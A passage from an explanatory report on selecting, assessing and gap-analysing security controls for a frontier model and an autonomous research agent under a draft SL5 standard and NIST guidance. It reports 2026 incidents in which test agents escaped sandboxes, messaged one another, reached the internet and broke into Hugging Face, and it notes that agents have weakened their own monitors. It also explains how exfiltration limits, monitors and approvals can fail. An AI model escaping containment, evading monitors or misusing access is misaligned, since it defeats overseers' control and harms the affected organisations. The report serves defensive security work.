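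The developer can partly compensate by making any one person less dangerous. When two people approve an operation on the weights, at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. NIST suggests rotating these duties so that a spy can't cultivate a regular partner. But if two of 20 custodians are spies and the developer pairs the custodians at random, the two will still share about one shift in 190. The developer should therefore let two people approve only a few small operations.

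### Suppliers and outside data

For suppliers, the draft mostly refers to NIST's existing guidance, SP 800-161. The developer keeps an inventory of suppliers ranked by how critical they are (SR-13), uses more than one supplier where it can (SR-3(1)) and passes its security terms on to subcontractors (SR-3(3)). It inspects critical hardware with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests (SR-10). Where it can't accept the risk of an outside component, it develops its own (SA-20).

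These entries are less detailed than those for the network. They don't specify how many suppliers are enough, or how many parts to X-ray, when the attacker is a state. Options are also limited because few companies make leading accelerators. The draft accepts other measures where there is no second supplier, and notes that the Trusted Foundry programme is open only to US government contractors.

Data is part of the supply chain too, and the staging area for outside data comes under AC-4. AC-4(15) applies the screening to anything a model might read, including code, configuration files, images and audio. The screening is meant to catch poisoned training data, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and other content meant to mislead a model. The draft also covers attacks on AI code reviewers, since hostile text might lead a reviewing model to approve a backdoor.

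Because the screening is still unreliable, Thiergart and colleagues ask developers to fund research into better methods. They also want developers to record which version of the software checked each item, so that a better version can recheck it. Rechecking helps with old files, but it doesn't fix a model that has already trained on them.

The human review in AC-4(9) covers only data that the automated screening flagged or could not process, so reviewers never see an attack that the screening misses. The developer can extend the review to a random sample of the data that passed. This won't catch a single poisoned document among millions, but it gives some estimate of how much gets through. Some attacks will still get through, so the developer should choose its other controls on the assumption that M may act on hostile instructions.

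### Parameters, extra assumptions and exclusions

The draft sets some parameters, such as the rescreening intervals, and leaves others to the organisation. The table shows possible entries for M. The numbers are illustrative, and the developer would need to justify each one.

| Control | Left to the developer | Possible entry for M |
|---|---|---|
| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | The outbound limit, and how often to test it | 1 kbit/s in total across all network routes; test every quarter and after any change to the boundary |
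| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Which actions need two people | Copying or altering weights, signing enclave code, changing the outbound limit, issuing drives |
| CM-7(5), approved software | How often to review the list | Monthly |
| AC-4(9), human review | How much flagged data people check | All code and training data, and one in ten other items; also a random 1 percent of data that passed |
| SR-10, inspection | What to inspect and when | Every encryption device and bandwidth limiter, and a random sample of accelerators, before use and once a year |

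The next step is to match the controls to the assumptions. The *SL5 Control Catalog* has a baseline version of SL5 and four optional additions. Two are "AI as Insider Threat" and "Distrust Construction Firms", and the other two are placeholders. This approach is sound. In *SAFE-AI*, from the research organisation MITRE, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) likewise advocate choosing controls to suit the level of risk that AI adds to a system.

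M's scope statement treats the model as a possible insider, so the developer needs the first option. Thiergart and colleagues think that defences against states substantially overlap with defences against a misaligned model, and much of the list above would hinder both. But a control does not protect against M if M operates it. M should therefore not sign code for the enclave, administer the outbound limit or make the final decision on whether outside data is safe, and no copy of M should count as one of the two people who approve an action.

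The second option deserves thought because the developer rents site B. A builder could leave a gap in the shielding or hide a transmitter in a wall, and either would be hard to find once the wall was closed. If the developer distrusts the builder, it can have its own vetted staff watch the work and measure the shielding afterwards, but it has to decide this before construction starts.

The last step is to record exclusions. A control that is missing from the draft is not an exclusion, since it may well be in the baseline. An exclusion is a decision, and the record should let someone else check it:

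> **SC-7, part b: separate subnetworks for public components.** The developer excluded this part because the network has no public components and SL5 draft 0.1 marks it "not applicable". The head of security approved the exclusion on 12 October 2026. The control returns to the list if the developer connects any public service.

"Not applicable" is a claim about the system, and an assessor can test it by looking for public components. Cost and difficulty don't make a control inapplicable. If no vendor sells an accelerator that meets SC-49, the control still applies to M, and the developer should keep SC-49 on the list as a requirement it can't yet meet.

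## Selecting the controls on what a deployed agent can do

The SL5 controls make it hard to steal or alter M's weights, but they do much less to stop an agent from misusing its legitimate access. If the research agent merged flawed code into the shared library, for example, all the selected controls could still work as designed, because no weights would leave the enclave and nobody would break in. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that draft 0.1 has no mitigations specific to misaligned AI, and the insider-threat option in the *SL5 Control Catalog* is part of a prototype. An autonomous agent therefore also needs controls on its actions.

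An agent can do harm by departing from its task or by following instructions that an attacker hid in a document (prompt injection). According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) define a "control incident" by the agent's "uninstructed" actions, which exclude those caused by prompt injection. The distinction helps investigators find the cause, but it shouldn't affect which controls the developer selects, because an agent whose account can delete saved models can delete them in either case.

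### Official guidance on agents

NIST plans an overlay for agents but had not published a draft by the start of December 2026. The project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), was called COSAiS until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it to comply with an executive order that has federal agencies write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI". Two of its five proposed use cases concern agents, one for a single agent and one for several working together.

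NIST's January outline (NIST, 2026) put the agent volume last in the series, which it planned to finish in 2027 if resources allowed. NIST meant to release the first two volumes as public drafts by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, but the project page doesn't list those either. A developer that needs agent controls soon will have to assemble its own set from the catalogue. This is compatible with NIST's plans, since it describes the overlays as an optional starting point. The January outline covers predictive AI, but parts of it are also useful for agents. For example, it applies least privilege to models and data pipelines as well as to people.

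In May 2026, CISA (2026) and the NSA released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the agencies want organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks and expand autonomy only as security controls mature. A developer that wants Level 3 autonomy could follow this advice by first running the agent at Level 1 and showing that the Level 3 controls work there.

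The definition of a control incident comes from ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, so the practices fit the research agent well. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

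NIST is also working on agent identity. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes ten tenets from October 2026, which NIST based partly on more than 600 responses to a concept paper. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans a practice guide with worked examples, but its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments.

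### Identity, permissions and credentials

Giving an agent a person's login is often the quickest way to get it working. The agent's actions then appear in the logs as that person's, and the security team can't shut the agent out without locking the person out too. The agent also gains access to everything the person can reach. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, calls this kind of sharing common and recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions.

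Each of the research agent's 100 copies should therefore have a separate identity, linked to the researcher who launched it. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, similarly proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity that other systems can verify. The closest entry in NIST's catalogue, IA-9 (service identification and authentication), is not in any of the three baselines, so the developer has to add it.

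A separate identity doesn't prevent the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone gets an agent to use access that they don't have themselves. For example, a researcher in one team might ask the agent to summarise another team's results. The system should allow an action only if both the agent and the person it is working for have permission. Combined data is harder to protect, because ten files that a researcher is allowed to read separately could reveal a complete method when the agent puts them together. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the concept paper behind NIST's tenets, lists this as an open question.

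Least privilege (AC-6) means giving an agent only the access its task requires. It limits the damage from both mistakes and takeovers, but Booth and colleagues ask how to apply it when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The developer can give the agent very little access at first and add a permission when the agent fails without it. The research agent would begin with its own copy of one project and a confined machine. NIST warns that even an agent with tight permissions may exploit a flaw or use leftover credentials, so the developer also has to remove old passwords and keys from anywhere the agent can read.

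Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen one. A static API key (a password that one program uses with another) works for anyone who copies it, and people often leave such keys in configuration files and logs. If the research agent's credential expires after an hour, a thief who finds it in last week's log can't use it. The developer can also require the agent to prove that it holds a separate private key each time it uses the credential, so a copied credential won't work without that key. This doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over the agent, because the agent can still provide the proof.

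Services should also check permissions for every action. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a software vendor's commentary on the May guidance, warns about systems that check once at startup and then reuse the answer. In such a system, if a researcher leaves a project at noon, an agent they launched that morning could keep reading the project's files all afternoon.

### Isolation, spending limits and run time

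The research agent works on a network with no outside connection, but if it can reach every machine there, it can still spread mistakes or malicious code. The October practices recommend single-use infrastructure and strict network allowlists, with traffic passing through a monitored gateway. Each run of the research agent therefore gets a fresh machine that can connect only to the services on a short list. The developer destroys the machine afterwards, along with anything the agent left on it.

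The network has to enforce the isolation, because telling an agent it is offline doesn't disconnect it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that in some of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's test machines had live internet access although the company had told the models they were in an offline simulation.

The safety of an allowlist depends on the services it includes. Data can leave through a code repository that accepts uploads, and one agent can pass instructions to another through a shared folder. For each permitted service, the developer should decide whether the agent may read, write or do both.

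Spending and run-time limits protect against an agent that repeats a costly mistake, and they also give an attacker less time to use the agent. Suppose the hospital stock agent may place one order a minute, each worth up to $2,000. If a person takes ten minutes to notice a problem and five more to stop the agent, it could place $30,000 of wrong orders. A nightly cap of $5,000 limits the loss even if nobody notices until morning. The cap should apply to the combined spending of all copies of the agent, because 100 copies with separate caps could spend $500,000 a night.

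The research agent on the isolated network uses computing time instead of money. Its target allows 100 copies to run for 12 hours, or 1,200 copy-hours in total, before a person has to renew the work. Software that the agent can't change has to count the hours, and a copy that launches another agent should have to share its own allowance with it. Without that rule, an agent could get around its run-time limit by starting a replacement just before reaching the limit.

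### Stopping the agent

Shutting down the model may leave much of the agent's work running. It might have started a long experiment or scheduled a job for the night, for example. A stop procedure therefore needs several steps:

1. Revoke the credentials of the agent and of everything it launched.
2. Cut its machines off from the network.
3. End its processes and cancel its scheduled jobs.
4. Preserve the machines and logs for investigators.

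Revoking credentials comes first because it also affects processes that nobody has found yet. Some services keep accepting revoked credentials until they expire, which is another reason to keep expiry times short.

The October practices call for drills and for mechanisms to block, contain or terminate agents quickly. Under the practices, developers should also find and restrict the ways an agent could persist after a shutdown, especially through copied weights and unmonitored inference. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that developers should confirm containment before agents resume work.

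In a drill, the security team stops a copy of the agent in the middle of a real task, records the time until its last action on any system, and then checks whether anything restarts. If the agent works at night, some drills should take place at night. Drills should also cover what happens to the interrupted work. Stopping the hospital stock agent prevents wrong orders, but someone still has to order insulin before morning. NIST's catalogue covers this under SI-17 (fail-safe procedures).

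### Tamper-evident logs

An agent that can edit its own logs can hide a mistake or an attack. A tamper-evident log links its entries with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. If *rₙ* is the newest entry and *hₙ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint, the new fingerprint is

*hₙ* = H(*rₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*)

Changing an old log entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the developer should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a separate system that the agent can't reach. A reviewer can then compare each copy with the matching fingerprint in the log.

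This method reveals altered entries but not events that nobody recorded. The system that receives an action should therefore write the log entry, and reviewers should verify the agent's account. The TechRadar article, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, makes the same recommendation and notes that agents have weakened their own monitors. It also criticises the October practices for listing the model, its surrounding software, the host and the network as things to monitor, but not the identity systems that record which permissions an agent used. Mitiga has a commercial interest in monitoring, but the criticism is reasonable because identity records come from a system the agent doesn't control.

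The research agent's logs need the same ISL3 protection as the research they record.

### Controls at each autonomy level

The developer still has to decide how strict each control should be at its target level. The middle column of this table lists the controls Reavis proposes. The right-hand column is inferred from the failures described above and is not a published standard. Each level keeps the controls of the levels below it unless the table replaces them.

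| Level | Proposed by Reavis | Inferred additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0: informs only | Checks on output quality and leaks of information | Own identity; no credentials for acting on other systems; tamper-evident log of requests and answers |
| 1: a person approves each action | A technical gate that holds every action until a person approves it | Least privilege; credentials that expire within an hour; network allowlist; log of who approved what; tested stop procedure |
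| 2: a person approves a plan | Enforcement of the approved plan; progress monitoring; ways to pause, cancel and roll back | Credentials that expire with the plan; spending and time limits for each plan; separate approval of irreversible steps |
| 3: free within boundaries | Machine-readable boundaries that software enforces; a route for referring exceptions to people; full logs of the agent's decisions | A fresh machine for each run; limits across all copies; approval of irreversible actions outside the agent's standing permissions; stop drills every quarter |
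| 4: people monitor and step in | Continuous monitoring, possibly around the clock; anomaly detection; a rapid kill switch; attribution of every action | Automatic stop if monitoring fails; monthly stop drills, including at night; permission for irreversible actions only if senior managers have accepted the specific risk |
| 5: sets its own goals | No deployment in businesses today | None |

Least privilege and short-lived credentials apply from Level 1, because if the approval gate fails, the agent can do whatever its account permits. The developer therefore shouldn't give a Level 1 agent broad access merely because a person is checking its actions.

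The table sets a minimum, and the agent's tools may require more controls. Reavis suggests that an agent that runs code might need a sandbox, resource limits and output checks at any autonomy level. For payments, he proposes human approval of each transaction at Level 1, limits on batch size at Level 2, and restrictions on amounts and vendors at Level 3. He leaves open whether any agent should have Level 4 autonomy over money or irreversible actions.

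The research agent stays at its Level 3 target only if software enforces all three approvals the target requires. If its account can delete saved models without approval, for example, the developer has to apply the Level 4 row until someone removes that permission.

### How far to rely on human approval

Approval works best for actions that are rare, hard to undo and easy for a person to judge. According to the vendor's commentary, the May guidance lists system resets, outbound network connections, deletion of critical records and requests to delete logs as examples. It also lets the system's designers and operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

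Approval becomes a weaker control when agents request it often. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" just to keep an agent working. It compares this to an attack on two-step login, in which a thief who has someone's password repeatedly triggers sign-in prompts until the victim accepts one. The comparison is plausible, but NIST doesn't cite a study of people reviewing agents' requests. Anthropic found that experienced users turn on full auto-approve more often. This is related evidence, but it doesn't show whether people who leave approvals on accept harmful actions without reading them.

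The number of requests alone can make careful review impossible. If each of the 100 copies ran one command a minute at Level 1, they would produce 6,000 requests an hour, or 75 for each of the 80 researchers. Harmful requests may also be too rare for most reviewers to stay alert for them. If about one request in 47,000 were harmful, the rate at which Anthropic's internal monitor blocked actions, someone who reviewed 200 requests a day would see a harmful one about every 235 working days.

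The developer can test its reviewers by adding harmless but dangerous-looking requests to the real ones. If the developer plants 60 such requests and the reviewers catch them all, that is fairly good evidence that they miss fewer than 5 percent of similar requests, since reviewers who missed 5 percent would have only about a 4.6 percent chance of catching all 60 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). This is only weak evidence about how well they would catch attacks that look different from the planted requests, and reviewers may be more careful if they know they are being tested.

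The approval software should show the reviewer the exact command and the files it affects, taken from the system rather than from the agent's summary. An agent might describe an action as "clearing old checkpoints" when it would delete the only usable copy of a model. The software should also prevent the agent from using the approval screen to ask for passwords. NIST notes that agents can request information from people during a task, which is useful for clarifying instructions but can also lead someone to hand over a credential.

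Instead of constantly approving actions, a person can approve a "flight plan" before the agent starts. NIST mentions such plans as a way to reduce consent fatigue, and they correspond to Level 2 on Reavis's scale. A person may pay more attention to one plan than to 50 separate prompts, but they can still miss a harmful step in a long plan, so they should approve any irreversible step separately. Software also has to prevent the agent from departing from the plan.

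Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* describes a trial in which Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone combine human approval with other checks on an agent that turns contracts into network access policies. Before a policy takes effect, the companies do a dry run, require a person to approve high-risk identity changes, and introduce the policy under controlled conditions. They also feed the agent conflicting or incomplete data to expose weaknesses. Vodafone's manager says the agent can finish in a day what takes an engineer several weeks. The project is a proof of concept described by its participants, so the account doesn't establish how many bad policies the checks would catch.

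The research agent can use similar measures to reduce the number of approvals it needs. A merge could first run against a copy of the library, then reach one team before the others. Deleting a saved model could move it to storage the agent can't access and keep it there for 30 days. A person would still approve the final deletion, but a mistaken request during the night would no longer destroy months of work.

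If each copy then asked for one merge in a 12-hour run, the 80 researchers would receive 100 requests, or slightly more than one each, so they would have time to read the code. A researcher who wants to finish an experiment may be too willing to approve its merge, so the developer should send the request to someone in another team that uses the library. Copying or altering the weights still requires two authorised people under AC-3(2).

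## Assessing which controls are in place and working

To find out how many of the controls on the developer's list for M and the research agent work, an assessor needs evidence about each one. The usual method comes from SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022), the companion to NIST's control catalogue. NIST last revised SP 800-53A in full in January 2022 and patched it in November 2023.

### Examine, interview and test

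SP 800-53A splits each control into determination statements, short claims that an assessor can settle one at a time. According to The Art of Service's summary of the method, *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.3*, the assessor must judge each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". "Other than satisfied" also covers cases where the assessor couldn't get enough information to decide.

The assessor can gather evidence by examining documents, equipment or activities, interviewing the people involved, or running a test. NIST defines a test as exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with its expected behaviour. The assessor also chooses how rigorous each method should be (basic, focused or comprehensive) and how large a sample to take, depending on what The Art of Service calls the "assurance needed". The controls that keep M's weights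 in the enclave against an OC5 attacker warrant comprehensive assessment.

Assessments should establish whether a control is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. NIST warns that they are not about checklists or simple pass/fail results. For example, a bandwidth limiter could be installed properly and hold traffic to exactly 1 Mbit/s, but still fail to protect a model small enough to be transferred out in a day at that speed.

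### Assessing the exfiltration control

SC-7(10), the control behind M's outbound limit, has three things to determine:

1. The developer has defined how often it will run exfiltration tests.
2. The developer prevents exfiltration.
3. The developer runs the tests as often as it said it would.

The first is easy to satisfy. In the wording on ATO Pathways' *SC-7.10*, the assessor determines only that "the frequency for conducting exfiltration tests is defined", so a defined frequency of once every ten years would pass. The SL5 draft doesn't set a frequency either. Gouvernement du Québec's *SC-07(10) Prévention de l'exfiltration* (2026) requires a test every year or after any significant change. A British defence standard reproduced on myctrl.tools requires one at least every 12 months, covering both authorised and covert channels. M's developer chose every quarter and after any change to the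 boundary, which is stricter than both.

**Documents.** The assessor examines the network diagram, the limiter's settings, the list of places that store weights and the reports of earlier tests. With these, they can redo the developer's calculations of M and every smaller version of it, and check whether anyone fixed the problems found in the last test. But the documents can look complete even when the diagram omits a connection, for example because a contractor added a maintenance line and nobody updated the diagram.

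Interviews can uncover temporary exceptions that were never added to the security plan, because engineers often know about them. The assessor might ask a network engineer how they would get a large file out of the enclave in a hurry, and ask the night shift what they do when the limiter breaks. However, people tend to describe the official procedure rather than their habits, and a spy will lie. Interviewing staff separately makes conflicting accounts easier to notice.

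To test the outbound rate limit, the tester puts a dummy file of random data in the enclave and tries to send it out. Random data is better than real weights because it can't be compressed and losing it does no harm. With a limit of 1 kbit/s, a one-megabyte file (8 × 10⁶ bits) should take 8,000 seconds, or about two hours and 13 minutes. If it arrives sooner, the limit isn't working.

The tester should use every network route at once. Suppose the enclave has three routes, each with its own 1 kbit/s limiter. Each route passes when tested alone, but together they carry 3 kbit/s, which cuts the time to steal M's weights at 1.15 bits per parameter from 36 years to 12. The developer's parameter was 1 kbit/s *in total*, so the assessor would record the second statement as other than satisfied. The first and third could still be satisfied, since the developer has set a frequency and kept to it.

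The finding for each part of a control matters because the overall grade can hide how serious a gap is. The *Annual Self-Assessment Template Completion Guidance*, used for US federal systems, gives each control one of three grades, with "partially satisfied" in the middle. That grade could apply to a developer that missed one quarterly test or to one whose model weights can be transferred out three times faster than planned. The template also has a column for deficiencies, and a reader should start there.

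Testers cannot reproduce an OC5 operation, but they can assume that such an attacker has already succeeded at the early steps. The developer gives the tester administrator access to a server inside the enclave, and the tester tries to exceed the outbound limit from there. If the hardware still enforces the limit, that is good evidence that the limiter works, whoever the attacker is. This test does not cover radio emissions or the encrypted drives that staff carry out by hand, which need separate tests.

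### Controls that someone else operates

An organisation that rents computing power inherits some of its controls from the provider. The hospital group with the overnight stock agent, for example, presumably relies on a cloud company to guard the data centre and destroy old disks. The group can't inspect these controls itself, so its assessor has to use the provider's evidence.

The assessor may receive little evidence about inherited controls. Continuum GRC, a compliance company, instructs cloud services built on another company's infrastructure to tick "inherited" in their security plans and write only that word as the description. Reviewers then decide whether the controls are appropriate. An assessor should ask for the infrastructure provider's assessment report and check its date, the services it covers and the duties it leaves to customers.

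Preventing exfiltration is often one of those duties. Mendix's *SC-07 (10) System and Communications Protection*, from a company that sells a software development platform, makes the customer responsible for safeguards against unauthorised exfiltration. A hospital that assumed its platform handled this would have no such safeguards, even though its providers had met their commitments. The federal template marks controls that systems at a shared data centre generally have in common, but the system's security officer must still verify each marking.

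### Samples and old evidence

Sampling works for things that are numerous and alike. If one script configured 2,000 servers, checking 50 gives a fair idea of whether the script works. Sampling is a poor way to find a rare exception, such as a tampered accelerator. If 40 machines have a route out of the enclave and one of them has no limit, a tester who picks ten at random has a 25 percent chance of finding it. The tester should try all 40, and sample only where a few failures wouldn't be enough to allow a theft.

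The assessor, not the developer, should choose the sample. A random selection is worth supplementing with machines likely to be unusual, such as the oldest server or one that staff rebuilt in a hurry after an outage.

Evidence also gets old. The federal template records when someone last assessed each control, and who, which is a simple way to spot a finding that nobody has renewed for two years. NIST expects ongoing assessment once a system is in operation, and the results support the decision to let it keep running. A date alone isn't enough for an AI system, though, because a change on Tuesday can invalidate a test from Monday:

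- **The developer makes a smaller version of M.** It would leave the enclave sooner at the same speed. The assessor should recalculate the theft time and test the routes from wherever the new version is stored.
- **A more capable model replaces M.** Earlier tests showed that the confined machines held a weaker model, so the developer has to repeat them with the new one.
- **The research agent gets access to another service.** The service may offer a new way to send data or instructions, even if the agent can only write to it. The tester should check what the service can reach, and the next stop drill should include anything the agent can start there.
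- **The developer switches off a safeguard for an experiment.** Evidence collected with the safeguard on doesn't apply to the experiment.

The last two bear directly on how AI agents reached outside systems in 2026.

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. The models were supposed to work in sandboxes without general internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they escaped the sandboxes, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model carried out most of this activity.

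The main intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but signs of trouble had appeared weeks earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, and according to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. An outage and a second alert followed on 4 and 5 July. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion, and connected the activity to the intrusion on 20 July.

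| Safeguard | What was wrong | What an assessment should have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | An internal service that supplied software packages had outside access of its own | Whether the boundary includes every service the agents can contact, and what each service can reach |
| Separation between runs | Many runs shared one credential for that service | Whether one run can leave anything that another can read, and whether logs can tell them apart |
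| Network rules | Their strictness varied with the type of work | Every configuration in use, including the loosest |
| Escalation | The leaders handling the July response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages, which another team had seen in May | Whether a planted alert reaches someone who has the authority to stop the run, and how long that takes |
| Restart after a repair | Testing resumed before OpenAI understood the wider failure of containment | A full repeat of the isolation test, by people who didn't make the repair |

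An assessment in June might not have found the flaws that the agents used, since some were unknown even to the software's maker. But it could have found that a service shared by many supposedly isolated agents was connected to the internet. It could also have found the escalation failures without any technical discovery. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and a drill with a planted alert would have had a good chance of exposing the problem.

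In early July, OpenAI closed the routes it had found, but the agents found another. Retesting a reported flaw can confirm that it is fixed, but this is a much narrower test than confirming that the sandbox is isolated.

OpenAI had also deliberately left out safeguards that it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. That is a legitimate reason, but it meant that containment depended more on the sandbox. OpenAI argues that its production guardrails would have recognised the activity as unsafe. An assessor could accept this as evidence about the products, but not about the test environment, where the guardrails weren't running. OpenAI also used hindsight to improve the monitors in its investigation so that they would recognise this kind of behaviour, so their results here may overstate how well they would catch something unfamiliar.

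An isolation test may also miss the behaviour it is meant to find if it gives the agent only easy tasks. OpenAI found that the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Agents that were stuck kept looking for other ways to succeed. The tester should include tasks that the agent can't complete inside the sandbox, place a dummy target outside the boundary, and have a person ready to stop the run.

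A tester should also look for harmful behavior that isn't malicious. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agent was looking for answers to its test, but its motive made little practical difference to the company whose servers it entered.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had reached outside systems during tests. TechRadar reported that some of the test machines had live internet access, although Anthropic had told the models they were in an offline simulation. An assessor who had read only the test instructions would have concluded that the machines were isolated, but trying to open an outside connection from each one before the run would have revealed the access within minutes.

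### Who should assess

Thiergart and colleagues' draft adapts the US government's rules for secret facilities, replacing the government accreditor with the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. They list among their unresolved questions whether such self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance compared to government accreditation".

There are practical reasons for the arrangement. A private company can't get a government accreditation just by asking for one, and its security officer knows the building better than any visitor. Every outsider who enters a Red Zone also needs an escort and leaves with some knowledge of its weak points, so an assessor's laptop would be an excellent target for an OC5 attacker.

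But the security officer may have chosen the builder, defended the budget and promised the board an opening date. Finding a gap in the shielding after the walls are closed would mean admitting an expensive mistake. Even an honest officer is likely to test for the problems they had in mind when they approved the design, and to miss the ones they overlooked then.

Ordinary government practice is stricter on this point. NIST calls for an independent assessor or team for any system in its moderate or high category, and a commercial SL5 site would hold something far more valuable than many moderate systems do. The assessor gathers the evidence, and a senior official of the organisation decides whether to accept the risk. A developer could divide the work the same way. Its security officer would still sign the accreditation, but would rely on findings from people who don't report to that officer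 and had no part in building the site.

NIST's draft procedures for its enhanced security requirements recognise self-assessments, independent third-party assessments and government-sponsored assessments. The developer's own staff are the obvious choice to repeat the outbound test every quarter. An independent team could assess the whole system before it opens and after major changes. Government specialists would be most useful for simulating a state's attack, because few private testers have comparable experience. Thiergart suggested in 2025 that the intelligence community could help by red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. None of these assessors should rely on M to write their test scripts or summarise their logs, since the scope statement treats M as a possible insider.

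An outside review can still miss problems with controls, because the client can decide what the reviewers examine. After the July incident, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. It also asked Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. They published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the observation in May, the alert in June, the repairs on 5 and 6 July or the detection on 19 July. The review could therefore explain much more about how the agents collaborated than about why the company took so long to stop them.

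For an SL5 assessment, the contract should let the assessor widen the scope when evidence points beyond it, choose the samples and tests, and report findings to the board without the security officer's approval. If the developer refuses any of these, the assessor should record the refusal next to the findings it affects.

### What outsiders can know about developers' security

People outside a developer rarely see any of this evidence, so they have to judge the developer's security from public statements, experts' estimates, outside ratings and news of breaches.

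Companies' statements are the most common source and the hardest to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI describe safeguards by their own standards, and a Google DeepMind recommendation of SL4 for a model does not mean that SL4 is in place. Statements after an incident often describe unfinished work. OpenAI said in August that it was building more isolated sandboxes and tightening access to model weights, but an assessor would want to know when that work was finished and who tested it.

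Taking part in a security project is even weaker evidence of compliance. Thiergart and colleagues thank security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing to the SL5 draft, but note that those listed don't necessarily endorse all of it. Their contributions also don't show that their employers comply with the draft.

The most direct estimate comes from a May 2025 talk by Thiergart, who judged that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that some very advanced ones might be starting on SL4, and that others were much lower. Her view deserves some weight because she deals with these companies directly as co-leader of the SL5 Task Force. But she presented it as her own estimate of something "not publicly stated anywhere", didn't name the companies or give evidence, and was arguing at the time for more investment in security. The estimate is also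 well over a year old. Some developers have probably improved their security since then, but their models have also become more valuable to thieves and better at escaping sandboxes.

Independent raters who work from public documents and companies' answers can only grade what companies choose to disclose. The 2025 AI Agent Index had this limitation. For SL5, the same approach would rate a developer that publishes a good policy but never checks its limiter above one that keeps an excellent system secret. No public rating appears to be based on an outsider's own tests of a leading developer's controls against theft by a state.

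Breaches are harder to dismiss, since a company has little reason to invent one. Thiergart cites an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design, although Google has a reputation as a leader in security. The July incident showed that OpenAI's research environment could not reliably contain the company's own agents. Neither case establishes a security level for the whole company, because each concerns particular controls at a particular time. OpenAI's timeline is public largely because the company wrote it down, so counting breaches would also favour developers that don't look for them or don't publish what they find.

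These sources can give reason to doubt a claim of SL5, but they can't confirm one. A customer or regulator who needs confirmation has to see the assessment itself, including its scope, the test dates and who chose the tests.

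## Comparing current controls with required ones

The imaginary developer now has a list of required controls for M and the research agent, and an assessor's findings on each control. Gap analysis compares the list with the findings. A gap is any difference between a required control and what the evidence shows is in place, so an untested control is a gap even if it probably works. According to the SL5 Task Force, current best practices at frontier AI companies don't reach SL5, so a first comparison will probably find many gaps.

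### Current and target profiles

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 is a general guide to managing security risk. It lists outcomes, such as established configuration management, and leaves the choice of safeguards to the organisation. In a quick-start guide to the framework, NIST (2024) explains how to compare two descriptions of the same organisation. The current profile records which outcomes the organisation achieves and to what extent. The target profile records the outcomes it wants and the priority of each. The procedure has five steps:

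1. Set the scope of the profiles.
2. Gather policies, requirements and information about threats.
3. Fill in both profiles.
4. Analyse the differences and write an action plan.
5. Carry out the plan and update the profiles.

NIST's sample row covers configuration management, or controlling how systems are set up and changed. The fictional organisation has a written policy, but staff follow it inconsistently and some systems have no approved settings. It rates itself 3 out of 5 and gives the outcome high priority. It aims to monitor every system continuously and automatically open a ticket whenever a setting departs from the approved one. Comparing the description of current practice with the goal shows what work remains, which can't be learned from the rating alone.

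A developer preparing for SL5 can use the same layout with one control per row. An outcome such as "the organisation protects its data" is too broad, because it could describe an outbound limit of 1 kbit/s or 1 Mbit/s. For SC-7(10), the current profile might read "software logs outbound traffic from the enclave, but nothing limits it". The target profile would specify a hardware limit of 1 kbit/s across all routes, tested every quarter.

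The target profile should also allow for changes the organisation expects, such as new technology or new threats. If the developer plans to make a small distilled version of M next year, it should set the outbound limit for that version now.

### Target, capability and achieved levels

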